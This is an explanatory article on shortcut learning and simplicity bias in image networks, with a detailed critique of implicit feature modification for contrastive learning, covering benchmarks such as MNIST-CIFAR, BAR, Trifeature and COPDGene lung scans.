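# Removing simple features to make neural networks learn harder ones

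## Shortcuts, simple features and how reliance on them is measured

A neural network trained to classify images can usually find more than one regularity that separates the classes in its training data, but only some of these regularities also hold in data from elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) applies the term to a wide range of failures, from image captioning to hiring software.

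Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network that labels green pasture "cow" does well on similar photographs but fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed this with a few pictures and a commercial tagging service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and did not include cow. The paper's main measurement used camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed spot and so keep the background nearly constant at each location. A classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% at new locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Scenery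 is probably not the only cause, because lighting and camera type also vary by location and still affect cropped images.

The medical example is better documented. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that a scan with pneumonia ranks above one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On new scans from the same two systems, the network reached 0.931, while ranking the scans by hospital alone reached 0.861. On scans from a third system, in Indiana, the network reached 0.815.

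The network could easily tell the hospitals apart. A second network, which the team trained to do this, identified the source of over 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH. One cue was a metal tag that technicians place in the corner of the image. Painting over the tag would not have helped much, because in a sample of NIH scans, on average 36 of 49 image regions were each enough by themselves to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

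Comparing hospitals always leaves other explanations open, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how much the pneumonia rate varied between the two sites. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data included only 39 pneumonia cases, but the direction of the change is clear.

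Researchers call data from the same source as the training set *in-distribution* and data from a changed source *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. OOD accuracy is the share of OOD examples that a model gets right. A model that relies on a shortcut usually has high in-distribution accuracy and poor OOD accuracy, so detecting the shortcut requires measuring both.

### Simple features, and two senses of losing one

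A *feature* is a property of the input. It is *simple* if a network extracts it quickly, like colour or a printed digit, and *complex* if a network extracts it slowly, like the shape of an object. It is *spurious* if it predicts the label in training but not under the distribution shift being studied. Whether a feature is simple is a separate question from whether it is spurious. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) point out in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* that a simple feature can be the right one to use.

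*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore others that predict equally well. It does harm when the simplest feature is spurious. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues argue in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) that this becomes more likely as tasks get harder, because a complicated task leaves more room for accidental patterns that are simpler than what the network is meant to learn.

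The bias results in *feature suppression*, where a network fails to represent a usable feature because another one already solves the task. This is an unintended effect of standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which only minimises the average training loss. In *feature removal*, a trainer deliberately weakens or erases a feature in the input, in the network's internal representation or through the loss. MIT News' *Avoiding shortcut solutions in artificial intelligence* describes one such method for contrastive learning (training without labels to tell similar items from dissimilar ones). The method's developers removed the simpler characteristics the model was using and had it solve the task both with and without them. This is an example of *multi-view training*, in which one or more models must solve the same task through more than one feature set. Researchers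 use these terms loosely. Tiwari and Shenoy, for instance, write "suppress" for deliberate removal.

### A two-feature example

Let each input be the pair (3y, y), where the label y is +1 or −1. Both numbers have the same sign as the label and differ only in scale. A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) and no bias computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label from its sign. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)).

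Multiplying each input by its label gives the same vector, (3, 1), for every example. The gradient on one example is −(3, 1)/(1 + e^(ys)), so each training step adds a positive multiple of (3, 1) to the weights, and they keep the ratio 3:1 throughout training. With weights c(3, 1), the score times the label is c(9 + 1) = 10c, and the first feature supplies nine tenths of it. If that feature is reversed at test time, so that the input is (−3y, y), the score times the label becomes c(−9 + 1) = −8c, and every answer is wrong. The second feature still matches the label in every case, and the classifier gives it positive weight, but too little to outweigh the first feature.

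Feature removal in this setting means adding a copy of each example with the first coordinate set to zero, (0, y). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss, with small enough steps and no bias term, converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest weight vector for which score times label is at least 1 on every example. Here the original examples require 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and the copies require w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies both conditions is (0, 1), since any vector with w₂ ≥ 1 has length at least 1. In the limit, the decision therefore doesn't depend on the first feature.

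The table gives the score times the label for both sets of weights, up to a positive constant. A positive value means a right answer.

| Test input | Trained on originals, weights (3, 1) | Limit with copies added, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training: (3y, y) | 10, all right | 1, all right |
| First feature reversed: (−3y, y) | −8, all wrong | 1, all right |
| First feature random: (±3, y) | 10 or −8, half right | 1, all right |
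| Second feature random: (3y, ±1) | 10 or 8, all right | 1 or −1, half right |

Training approaches this limit slowly, however. After the first step the weights are in the ratio 3:2, and the classifier still gets every reversed input wrong. It gets them right only once w₂ exceeds three times w₁. From then on, w₂ grows like log t and w₁ like log log t, where t is the number of steps, so w₁/w₂ shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the limit falls as 1/log t for almost every data set, and slightly more slowly in some degenerate cases. This toy example is one of those cases, because the original examples lie exactly on the margin but do not help determine the limit's direction. Soudry and colleagues prove their theorem for plain gradient descent, and note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different bias.

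All of this assumes that the second coordinate is worth learning. If it is noise that agrees with the label half the time, no weights can classify all the copies correctly, so the data are not separable and the maximum-margin argument no longer applies. The weight w₂ stays at zero, w₁ keeps growing, and the classifier returns to the first feature. The copies only add a fixed amount to the loss. The result is worse if the second coordinate matches the label by accident in training and becomes noise at test time. The added copies then make the classifier rely on the second coordinate instead of the first, which still predicts the label, and test accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, as in the last row of the table.

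### Randomising one feature

Both features in the toy example are equally simple, since either can be separated with a single threshold, and the network relies on the first because it is larger. In real networks, a feature's complexity also matters. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A coordinate with all positives on one side and all negatives on the other needs one piece, while a coordinate on which the classes alternate in five separate bands needs four.

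They proved a more extreme result for a network with one hidden layer than the toy example had shown. The data had one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate were larger than those on the banded one by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and the banded weights had hardly moved from their random starting values. This holds even when the banded coordinate separates the classes by a much wider margin, although a maximum-margin classifier would use both coordinates.

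To measure this reliance in large networks, researchers train them on constructed data in which two features each predict the label, then randomise one feature at test time. The randomised feature keeps its usual range of values but has no connection with the label. The network depended on that feature if accuracy falls to chance, and did not if accuracy stays the same.

The best-known data of this kind are the MNIST-CIFAR collages of Shah and colleagues. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. The digit is the simple feature and the vehicle is the complex one. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

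Four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all reached 100% accuracy after training. Randomising the vehicles did not change the networks' accuracy, but randomising the digits reduced it to chance. Yet the vehicles alone are nearly sufficient, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only to tell the same cars and trucks apart.

Accuracy alone can mislead. In the toy example, randomising the second feature leaves every answer right but moves the score between 10c and 8c, so someone looking only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores that feature. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the raw scores. Randomising the vehicles left the distribution of scores essentially the same, which is much better evidence that the network ignores the photograph than unchanged accuracy would be.

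The networks were able to learn the complex features in the synthetic data. When retrained on the same number of examples without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. With the simple feature present, they did not use the complex ones, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The same happened when the simple feature was less predictive. In one data set, a noisy linear coordinate could support at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band coordinates could support 100%. The networks reached about 95%, and randomising the noisy coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy on the training distribution as well as off it. A wide search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not fix the problem, and neither ensembles of independently trained networks nor adversarial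 training (on deliberately perturbed inputs) got the networks to use the complex features.

It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) remark in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The two features in a collage occupy separate halves of the image, so swapping one is easy, but it is harder to swap the pasture under a cow in a photograph.

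The test also measures only which features a network's decisions use. To find out whether the network contains a feature, researchers use a *linear readout*, in which they freeze the network, train a linear classifier to predict the feature from its internal representation, and report the classifier's accuracy. A feature can be perfectly readable inside a network whose answers don't use it, so strictly speaking, only low readout accuracy is evidence of feature suppression.

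In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the role of simplicity in a different way. They coloured handwritten digits so that in 99% of the training images each digit had its own colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased data. When they trained the network to name the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading cue, it scored 99.97%, compared with 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but it greatly reduced accuracy only when the misleading cue was the easier one to learn. *Conflicting examples* are those in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, here the 1% of images with the wrong colour. When colour was the misleading cue, the loss on these examples rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on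 the other images was close to zero.

### Biased Activity Recognition

Nam and colleagues also built the photographic benchmark on which several of the later methods report results, Biased Activity Recognition, or BAR. It has six actions, and in the training set each action comes with one kind of place:

- climbing, on a rock wall
- diving, underwater
- fishing, at the surface of the water
- racing, on a paved track
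- throwing, on a playing field
- vaulting, against the sky

The test set shows the same actions in other places, such as climbing on ice. The images came from two existing collections and from Google Image Search. Paid workers sorted them by answering yes-or-no questions about the action and the setting and drawing a box around the part of the image that revealed the setting. The 1,941 images with typical settings went into the training set, and the other 654 went into the test set.

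By design, then, the test set contains only conflicting examples and the training set contains none. This rules out an obvious remedy, finding the few training images that break the pattern and giving them more weight. Tiwari and Shenoy say the lack of such images is what makes the benchmark hard.

In the original paper, a standard network averaged 51.85% accuracy on the test set. Guessing among six classes would give about 17%, so either the network recognises something besides the place, or the new places sometimes resemble the old ones. The network had also been pretrained on another image collection, which may have given it some knowledge of people and postures.

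BAR scores are hard to compare. The set is small (fishing has 42 test images, so one image changes that class's accuracy by more than two percentage points), and the baseline's standard deviation was nearly six points over three runs. Later variants also have the same name but a different composition. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) uses versions in which 1% or 5% of the training images are conflicting, and the undefended network averages 68.00% on the 1% version. Comparing scores on these versions with scores on the original set would credit a method with a gain that came from the data.

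### Why the training data cannot identify the intended feature

BAR's training set fits the task of naming the place as well as it fits the task of naming the action. Every image labelled as diving is underwater and every underwater image is labelled as diving, so someone who wanted a classifier of places could have assembled the same images with the same labels.

A learning algorithm whose only input is those files returns the same model whichever of the two tasks its user had in mind. If the model is then shown somebody throwing a ball underwater, the correct answer is "throwing" for the first task and the label that went with underwater scenes for the second. The model gives one answer, so it is wrong for at least one of the tasks. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help. Teney and colleagues call such a task underspecified because, if shape and background predict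 the training labels equally well, the data lack the information needed to choose between them.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. Any of three features was enough to classify every training image correctly: the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). People choose shape, but the network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

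Which feature the network uses in such a case depends on its built-in preferences, including simplicity bias. Changing these preferences changes which feature it uses but doesn't justify the choice. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location in the star-and-moon task, because it handles all parts of an image alike. But anyone who chooses that architecture for this purpose has already decided that location should not matter, and that decision did not come from the data.

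Some outside information is therefore needed. Teney and colleagues list several forms: training data from several environments in which the spurious feature behaves differently, pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that matters, or an expert's inspection of what a model attends to. Using a few labelled examples from the new conditions to choose among trained models also works. A validation set held back from the training data is not enough, because a model that relies on the background scores just as well on it as one that relies on the person.

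Feature removal is subject to the same constraint. Erasing whatever a network learned first and keeping only what it learns next assumes that the first feature was the unwanted one. Training one network with that feature and another without it assumes only that some second feature is worth having. But the two networks will disagree on a picture of a climber on ice, and someone still has to decide which one to believe.

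## Implicit feature modification: removing what a contrastive model already uses

The method that MIT News described is called implicit feature modification (IFM). Robinson, Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). It uses unlabeled images to train an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its *embedding*). Other people later train classifiers on these embeddings, often for tasks nobody had planned for when training the encoder. If the encoder has dropped a feature, those classifiers cannot use it, however good their labels are.

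### Contrastive learning and InfoNCE

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match variants of the same image. The training program makes two random variants of an image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. One is the *anchor* and the other is its *positive*. Variants of other images are *negatives*, and the encoder has to place the anchor closer to its positive than to any negative. The *similarity* of two embeddings is their dot product. All embeddings have length 1, so this is the cosine of the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1.

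InfoNCE turns the matching task into a loss. Let s⁺ be the similarity between anchor and positive, and s₁ to sₘ the similarities between the anchor and the m negatives. The loss for one anchor is

ℓ = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₘ/τ)) ]

The fraction in brackets is a softmax, the probability of picking the positive if each candidate's chance is proportional to its exponential. Training minimises the average of ℓ over all anchors.

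The constant τ, the *temperature*, controls how much the closest negatives dominate the sum. A negative at similarity 0.9 has 2.2 times the weight of one at 0.5 when τ = 0.5, and about 3,000 times the weight when τ = 0.05. Results depend heavily on this setting. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists the values that different studies chose and proposes a version of the loss without a temperature.

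*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) calls InfoNCE widely used and describes the usual routine of training the encoder without labels, then either fine-tuning it or putting a small classifier on top. The experiments below repeatedly use two implementations, SimCLR and MoCo-v2. SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch of images, while MoCo-v2 keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches.

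A shortcut in this setting is an easy way to do the matching. A workshop poster by Robinson and colleagues gives the example of two pictures, one of a moving dog in the sun and one of a resting cat in the shade. An encoder can tell them apart by the light alone, and if the light is usually enough, it may never learn to represent the animal.

### Why the loss lets features disappear

Robinson and colleagues proved two results about feature suppression. They say an encoder *suppresses* a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, so no classifier could recover the feature from the embedding.

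The first result is that InfoNCE has optimal solutions that suppress a given feature and others that represent it. The proof takes the number of negatives to infinity, where the loss splits into two terms. One is lowest when both variants of every image have the same embedding, and the other is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere of possible values. Suppose each feature, taken alone, varies evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. Then an encoder that outputs only an image's colour minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only its shape.

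Real features rarely satisfy that assumption. Ten colours occupy only ten points of a sphere, so an encoder can usually lower the loss by adding a second feature. The proposition also doesn't predict which of the optimal solutions training will find. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) develop a theory of this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. They identify the bias of gradient descent towards simpler solutions as a key factor in feature suppression, and propose larger embeddings and better image variants as remedies.

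The second result is that, under the same assumptions as before, every optimal encoder suppresses a feature that is the same for all the items in a comparison. Suppose the anchor, the positive and the negatives are all red in one comparison and all blue in the next. Colour never helps with the matching, so the encoder does best by spreading the red images over the whole sphere, and the blue images too. Red and blue images then have the same distribution of embeddings, which means the encoder has suppressed colour.

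If an encoder relies on colour, negatives that share the anchor's colour are hard for it to tell apart from the anchor. Training on these negatives pushes the encoder towards other features, but if training concentrates on them too strongly, the encoder stops representing colour.

### The trade-off on Trifeature

To see this happen, Robinson and colleagues needed images with known features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had built such a set, Trifeature, in *What shapes feature representations?*. Each image shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. The set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations. More recently, *SynCo* (2026) pairs Trifeature images to test models that combine two inputs.

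Colour was the easiest feature for Hermann and Lampinen to read from an untrained network, and they could read it perfectly from the last convolutional layer. They could also read shape and texture better than chance, with shape more accurate than texture. When they trained classifiers on labels that two features predicted equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read than before training.

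Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on Trifeature and made the matching harder by either lowering the temperature or sampling more negatives close to the anchor. They left out the usual colour changes when making variants, since these would have damaged the colour feature. Linear readouts were good for colour and poor for shape and texture when matching was easy, but harder matching improved shape and texture and made colour worse. Texture readouts were better than shape readouts throughout, whereas Hermann and Lampinen had found the reverse when training with labels, so which of two features is "simpler" depends partly on the training task.

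The same trade-off appeared in a second data set, STL-digits, which consists of photographs of objects with a handwritten digit copied into each cell of a three-by-three grid. Harder matching improved the readout for the object and worsened it for the digit. When the matching was too easy, the readout for the object was worse after training than at random initialization.

The team also compared 33 Trifeature encoders and found that those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to have a lower error on colour but higher errors on shape and texture. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the encoders were trained with different temperatures and with negatives of different hardness, while the team calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. This favoured encoders trained at 0.5 with ordinary negatives, which were also the ones that represented colour well.

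The trade-off is also less regular than it appears in the original plots. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained plain SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures. As the temperature was lowered, the readout accuracy for shape rose from 0.44 at 0.5 to 0.81 at 0.25, then fell to 0.66 at 0.1, while the accuracy for colour stayed at 1.00.

### Deriving the altered loss

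IFM is meant to add new features without losing the old ones. It starts from an imaginary adversary who can move the embeddings of the positive and of each negative by at most ε to maximize the loss. The method is called "implicit" because the adversary changes the embeddings, not the images.

Call the anchor's embedding v and the positive's embedding v⁺. The loss depends on v⁺ only through the dot product v·v⁺, and it rises as that product falls. Of all shifts of length ε, the one that lowers the product most points directly away from the anchor, which gives v⁺ − εv. Because v has length 1, the similarity drops by exactly ε. By the same argument, the worst shift for a negative points towards the anchor and raises its similarity by ε. The altered loss is therefore

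ℓ_ε = −log [ e^((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / (e^((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + e^((s₁ + ε)/τ) + … + e^((sₘ + ε)/τ)) ]

Most adversarial training searches for the worst change with repeated gradient steps. IFM finds it with a formula, so Robinson and colleagues could implement the method in two lines of code, without extra computation. The shifted embeddings no longer have length 1. The team tried two versions that restore the length, but neither did better overall.

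Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−ε/τ) leaves its value unchanged, removes the ε from every negative, and changes the positive's exponent to (s⁺ − 2ε)/τ. The adversary therefore only subtracts 2ε from the positive's similarity. This is a *margin*, because the positive's similarity must be 2ε higher relative to the negatives to reach the same loss. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Through the Lens of Margins* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that such margins are standard in face recognition. Other groups have added them to contrastive learning without reference to removing features.

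A small example has one positive at similarity 0.9 and two negatives at 0.2 and 0.0, with τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

| | Similarity | e^(s/τ) | Shifted similarity | e^(s/τ) after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 90.02 | 0.8 | 54.60 |
| Negative 1 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.3 | 4.48 |
| Negative 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Probability of the positive | | 0.960 | | 0.899 |
| Loss | | 0.040 | | 0.106 |

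The loss rises to more than 2.5 times its former value. Subtracting 0.2 from the positive and leaving the negatives unchanged gives the same loss, 0.106.

IFM minimises (L + αL_ε)/2, where L is the average standard loss, L_ε is the average altered loss and α is normally 1. L is meant to keep the encoder using the features it already uses, while L_ε is meant to make it find others.

### Does this remove a feature?

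IFM removes features only in a loose sense. In the two-feature example of the previous section, the copies had the first coordinate set to zero, so a classifier could not use it. The IFM adversary instead takes a fixed amount off the similarity, whichever feature produced it. In the worked example, the positive still leads the nearest negative by 0.8 to 0.3, so an encoder that relied entirely on colour would still solve the altered task with colour, but by a smaller margin. Closing the gap would take an ε of 0.35, well above the 0.05 to 0.2 that Robinson and colleagues used for photographs.

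They use images to argue that the shifts correspond to real features. They took an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved the embedding of a positive away from its anchor, and looked up the nearest real image. With ε = 0.1, a picture of a car led to a different car in a similar pose and colour. With 0.2, the pose and colour changed, and with 1, the type of vehicle changed too. This evidence is limited to a few chosen pictures, and the largest change occurred at an ε far outside the range used to train on photographs. They also acknowledge that the method gives no immediate way to tell which features a shift has removed.

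Let q be the probability that the standard loss assigns to the positive. The analysis by Rho and colleagues implies that, for a single anchor, a margin of 2ε multiplies the whole gradient with respect to the similarities by 1/(1 − (1 − e^(−2ε/τ))q). This factor is close to 1 when the encoder fails on the anchor (q near 0) and approaches e^(2ε/τ) when it succeeds (q near 1). In the example, the factor is about 2.5, but it would be about 1.5 if the positive's similarity were only 0.3.

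So for any one anchor, the altered loss pulls the similarities in the same direction as the standard loss but more strongly, and the increase is greatest for anchors that the encoder already matches well. Standard training nearly stops on those anchors, but with the margin the encoder can keep lowering the loss by representing further differences between the images. The formula may also explain why colour survives. The margin leaves the relative weights of an anchor's negatives unchanged, whereas lowering the temperature shifts weight towards the negatives most like the anchor, which are the ones that share its colour.

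On this reading, the two losses are less like separate tasks than described. For the anchor in the example, training on their average affects the similarities exactly as a single margin of about 0.12 would.

### Gains on Trifeature and on photographs

Robinson and colleagues trained encoders on Trifeature with ε = 0.1 at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and averaged three runs of each. The readouts for colour, texture and shape improved at every temperature. This is the best evidence for the method, since neither changing the temperature nor using harder negatives had improved all three readouts at once. On STL-digits, the readout for the suppressed object improved only slightly, but the readout for the digit did not get worse.

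Ordinary photographs have no list of known features, so the team measured how accurately a linear readout identified the kind of object shown. They tested SimCLR and MoCo-v2 on four photograph datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and tinyImageNet). IFM beat the standard loss in all eight combinations, for every ε they tried between 0.05 and 0.2. On CIFAR-100 with MoCo-v2, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.3% at the best ε.

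On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, MoCo-v2 scored 80.4% with the standard loss and 81.1% with IFM at ε = 0.05, averaged over five runs. The larger values of ε gave 80.9% and 80.7%. (The paper's text puts the gain at 0.9 points and an appendix has 80.5% rising to 81.4%, but the table of five-run averages shows a gain of 0.7.) The run-to-run spread was about 0.1 points for the standard loss, so the gain is probably real. It is also small compared with the effect of ordinary tuning, since the same baseline reached only 71.8% with MoCo-v2's recommended settings for the full ImageNet.

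The team also trained encoders on the altered loss alone. Over the eight combinations these averaged 76.0%, compared with 75.9% for the standard loss, and using the two losses together beat both. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that encoders learn complementary features from the two losses. They may be right, but the averages fit equally well with the explanation that combining the losses acts like a smaller margin, and that the full margin was too large. Training on the altered loss alone with a smaller ε, or taking separate readouts of colour, texture and shape for each loss, would help to decide between these explanations.

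Research on margins suggests that gains of this size should be expected. Rho and colleagues broke the effect of margins into four parts and tested each. Two parts mattered most, and they describe the other two as bringing only marginal improvement. One of these lesser parts is the effect they attribute to a subtractive margin, which keeps the gradient from vanishing on anchors that are nearly solved.

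### Lung scans

The medical test used CT scans of 9,180 people from COPDGene, a multi-centre study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Robinson and colleagues trained an encoder on the scans and then predicted five clinical measures from the embeddings. Two come from breathing tests: FEV1pp, which is based on the volume of air a person can force out in one second, and FEV1/FVC, which is that volume as a share of all the air the person can breathe out. For these, the team reported R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. The other three are grades of breathlessness and of two types of emphysema visible in the scan, centrilobular and paraseptal. For the grades, they reported how often the prediction was exactly right and how often it was within one grade. All figures are averages over five-fold cross-validation.

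| Measure | Standard loss | IFM, ε = 0.1 | IFM, ε = 0.2 | IFM, ε = 0.5 | IFM, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log FEV1pp (R²) | 0.566 | 0.615 | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| log FEV1/FVC (R²) | 0.661 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
| Centrilobular emphysema, exact | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.5% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| Centrilobular, within one grade | 81.8% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| Paraseptal emphysema, exact | 55.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
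| Paraseptal, within one grade | 84.4% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| Breathlessness, exact | 50.4% | 50.4% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Breathlessness, within one grade | 72.5% | 72.8% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 71.9% |

The gains on the breathing tests are solid. R² for log FEV1pp rose by 0.049 at ε = 0.1, while the standard deviation across folds was about 0.005. The altered loss alone produced roughly half of this gain, raising R² to 0.591.

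IFM helped less clearly with the grades. At the setting that was best for the breathing tests, exact accuracy on centrilobular emphysema fell by 1.4 points, and most of the other differences in the lower six rows are about as large as the variation between folds. Robinson and colleagues write that IFM improves all the predictions, though some of the improvements are not statistically significant, and that ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.0 each improve the results on every task. Their table doesn't support the second claim, because exact accuracy on paraseptal emphysema fell at 0.5 and both breathlessness scores fell at 1.0. For each measure, at least one value of ε beat the standard loss, but that is much easier to achieve with four values to choose from.

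### Robust and non-robust features

A further experiment tested what kind of features the better encoders had gained. Networks can often classify images by faint pixel patterns that people don't notice, and tiny changes to the pixels can overwrite these patterns. Researchers call such features *non-robust*. They use *robust* for features that survive the changes, such as an object's visible shape.

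To separate the two, Robinson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, picked a random label for each training image, and changed the pixels in small steps until the classifier gave that label. A person would still see the original object in the changed image. They made two training sets from the changed images, one with the original labels and one with the random labels. In the second set, the visible object no longer matches the label, so a new classifier trained on this set can succeed on normal test images only by using the pixel patterns.

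With the original labels, the IFM encoders were more accurate on normal test images than the SimCLR encoders. With the random labels, the IFM encoders averaged 55.5% and the SimCLR encoders 56.7%. The team concludes that IFM strengthens robust features and has no significant effect on non-robust ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team built a separate set of changed images for each encoder. But given the similar scores with random labels, an IFM encoder almost certainly still contains plenty of pixel-level information that a later classifier could misuse.

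### The public account and the missing shift

MIT News presented IFM as a way to make predictions more reliable, with the hospital tag in pneumonia X-rays as the motivating example. According to the article, the encoder improved on texture, shape and colour at the same time in a test with vehicle pictures, and on every feature evaluated in the lung scans.

The vehicle test combines two separate parts of the paper. The vehicles appear only in the visual demonstration, which didn't measure accuracy, and the three improved readouts come from Trifeature's artificial shapes. The statement about the lung scans repeats the paper's own claim and has the same problem.

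A bigger difficulty is that no experiment in the paper resembles the hospital example. In Trifeature, colour, texture and shape vary independently, so none of them can mislead a classifier about another. The test photographs and lung scans came from the same collections as the training ones. Holding out some of COPDGene's centres would have been a natural test, but the paper reports no such result. The appendices also contain no test set that comes from a different source or in which a shortcut predicts the wrong label.

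The nearest thing is a comparison with a method that attacks the input images during training. That method did better than IFM on test images with adversarially changed pixels, but worse on clean images. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that IFM is not suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts. A metal tag in the corner of an X-ray is larger than a pixel pattern, but it is not clearly one of the high-level features that IFM is meant to handle.

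Linear readouts cannot fill this gap because they show only that a feature is available in the embedding. A classifier trained on images where every cow stands on grass can still rely on the grass instead of the animal, and IFM doesn't prevent this.

Other work on contrastive learning has studied changed conditions more directly. Ge et al. (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, created negatives that keep an image's texture and reported better generalisation, especially on data from other domains. Theoretical work on changed conditions has lagged behind. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, note that existing analyses assume the later task's classes come from the same distribution as the encoder's training data.

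### A retest with a dominant digit

Later groups tried IFM on data with a planted easy feature. Bleeker et al. (2024) used images with captions. Zhang and colleagues used images alone, comparing IFM with plain SimCLR on Trifeature, on photographs of faces and on CIFAR-MNIST, which adds a handwritten digit to a small photograph as a fourth colour channel. They picked the best of three temperatures for each method.

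On Trifeature, IFM worked as originally reported. The readout for shape rose from 0.81 to 0.99, while texture stayed at 0.99 and colour at 1.00. On the faces, IFM was slightly worse than SimCLR on all three attributes, and the largest drop was in recognising a smile, from 0.75 to 0.70. On CIFAR-MNIST, the readout for the photograph was 0.29 with SimCLR and 0.11 with IFM, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing. Over all eight readouts, IFM averaged 0.82 and SimCLR 0.83.

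Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their table gives single figures without any measure of spread. The 0.29 also depends on the temperature setting, since plain SimCLR fell to 0.10 at the other two temperatures tested. Neither encoder learned much about the photographs, so these results don't show that IFM destroys a feature that standard training finds. The digit was so dominant that IFM's small margin evidently did not force the encoder to use other features.

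Their alternative, multistage contrastive learning, removes features in a stronger sense. It trains one encoder normally and groups the images by their embeddings. It then trains a second encoder whose negatives all come from the anchor's own group, so the features the first encoder used no longer separate the anchor from its negatives. It repeats this step for a third encoder. Each later encoder may well lose the earlier features, as the second proposition of Robinson and colleagues predicts, but the final embedding keeps them because it joins the outputs of all three. The readout for the CIFAR photograph reached 0.87 while the digit readout stayed at 0.99, and the average over all eight readouts was 0.93.

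The multistage method gets part of that advantage from training three encoders for 200 epochs each, compared with one for IFM, and from giving the linear classifier an embedding three times as wide. The number of stages it needs is also hard to predict. In a longer run with only two groups per stage, the photograph stayed suppressed through the fourth stage and then suddenly became readable at the fifth.

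## The same method tested on planted shortcuts in images and captions

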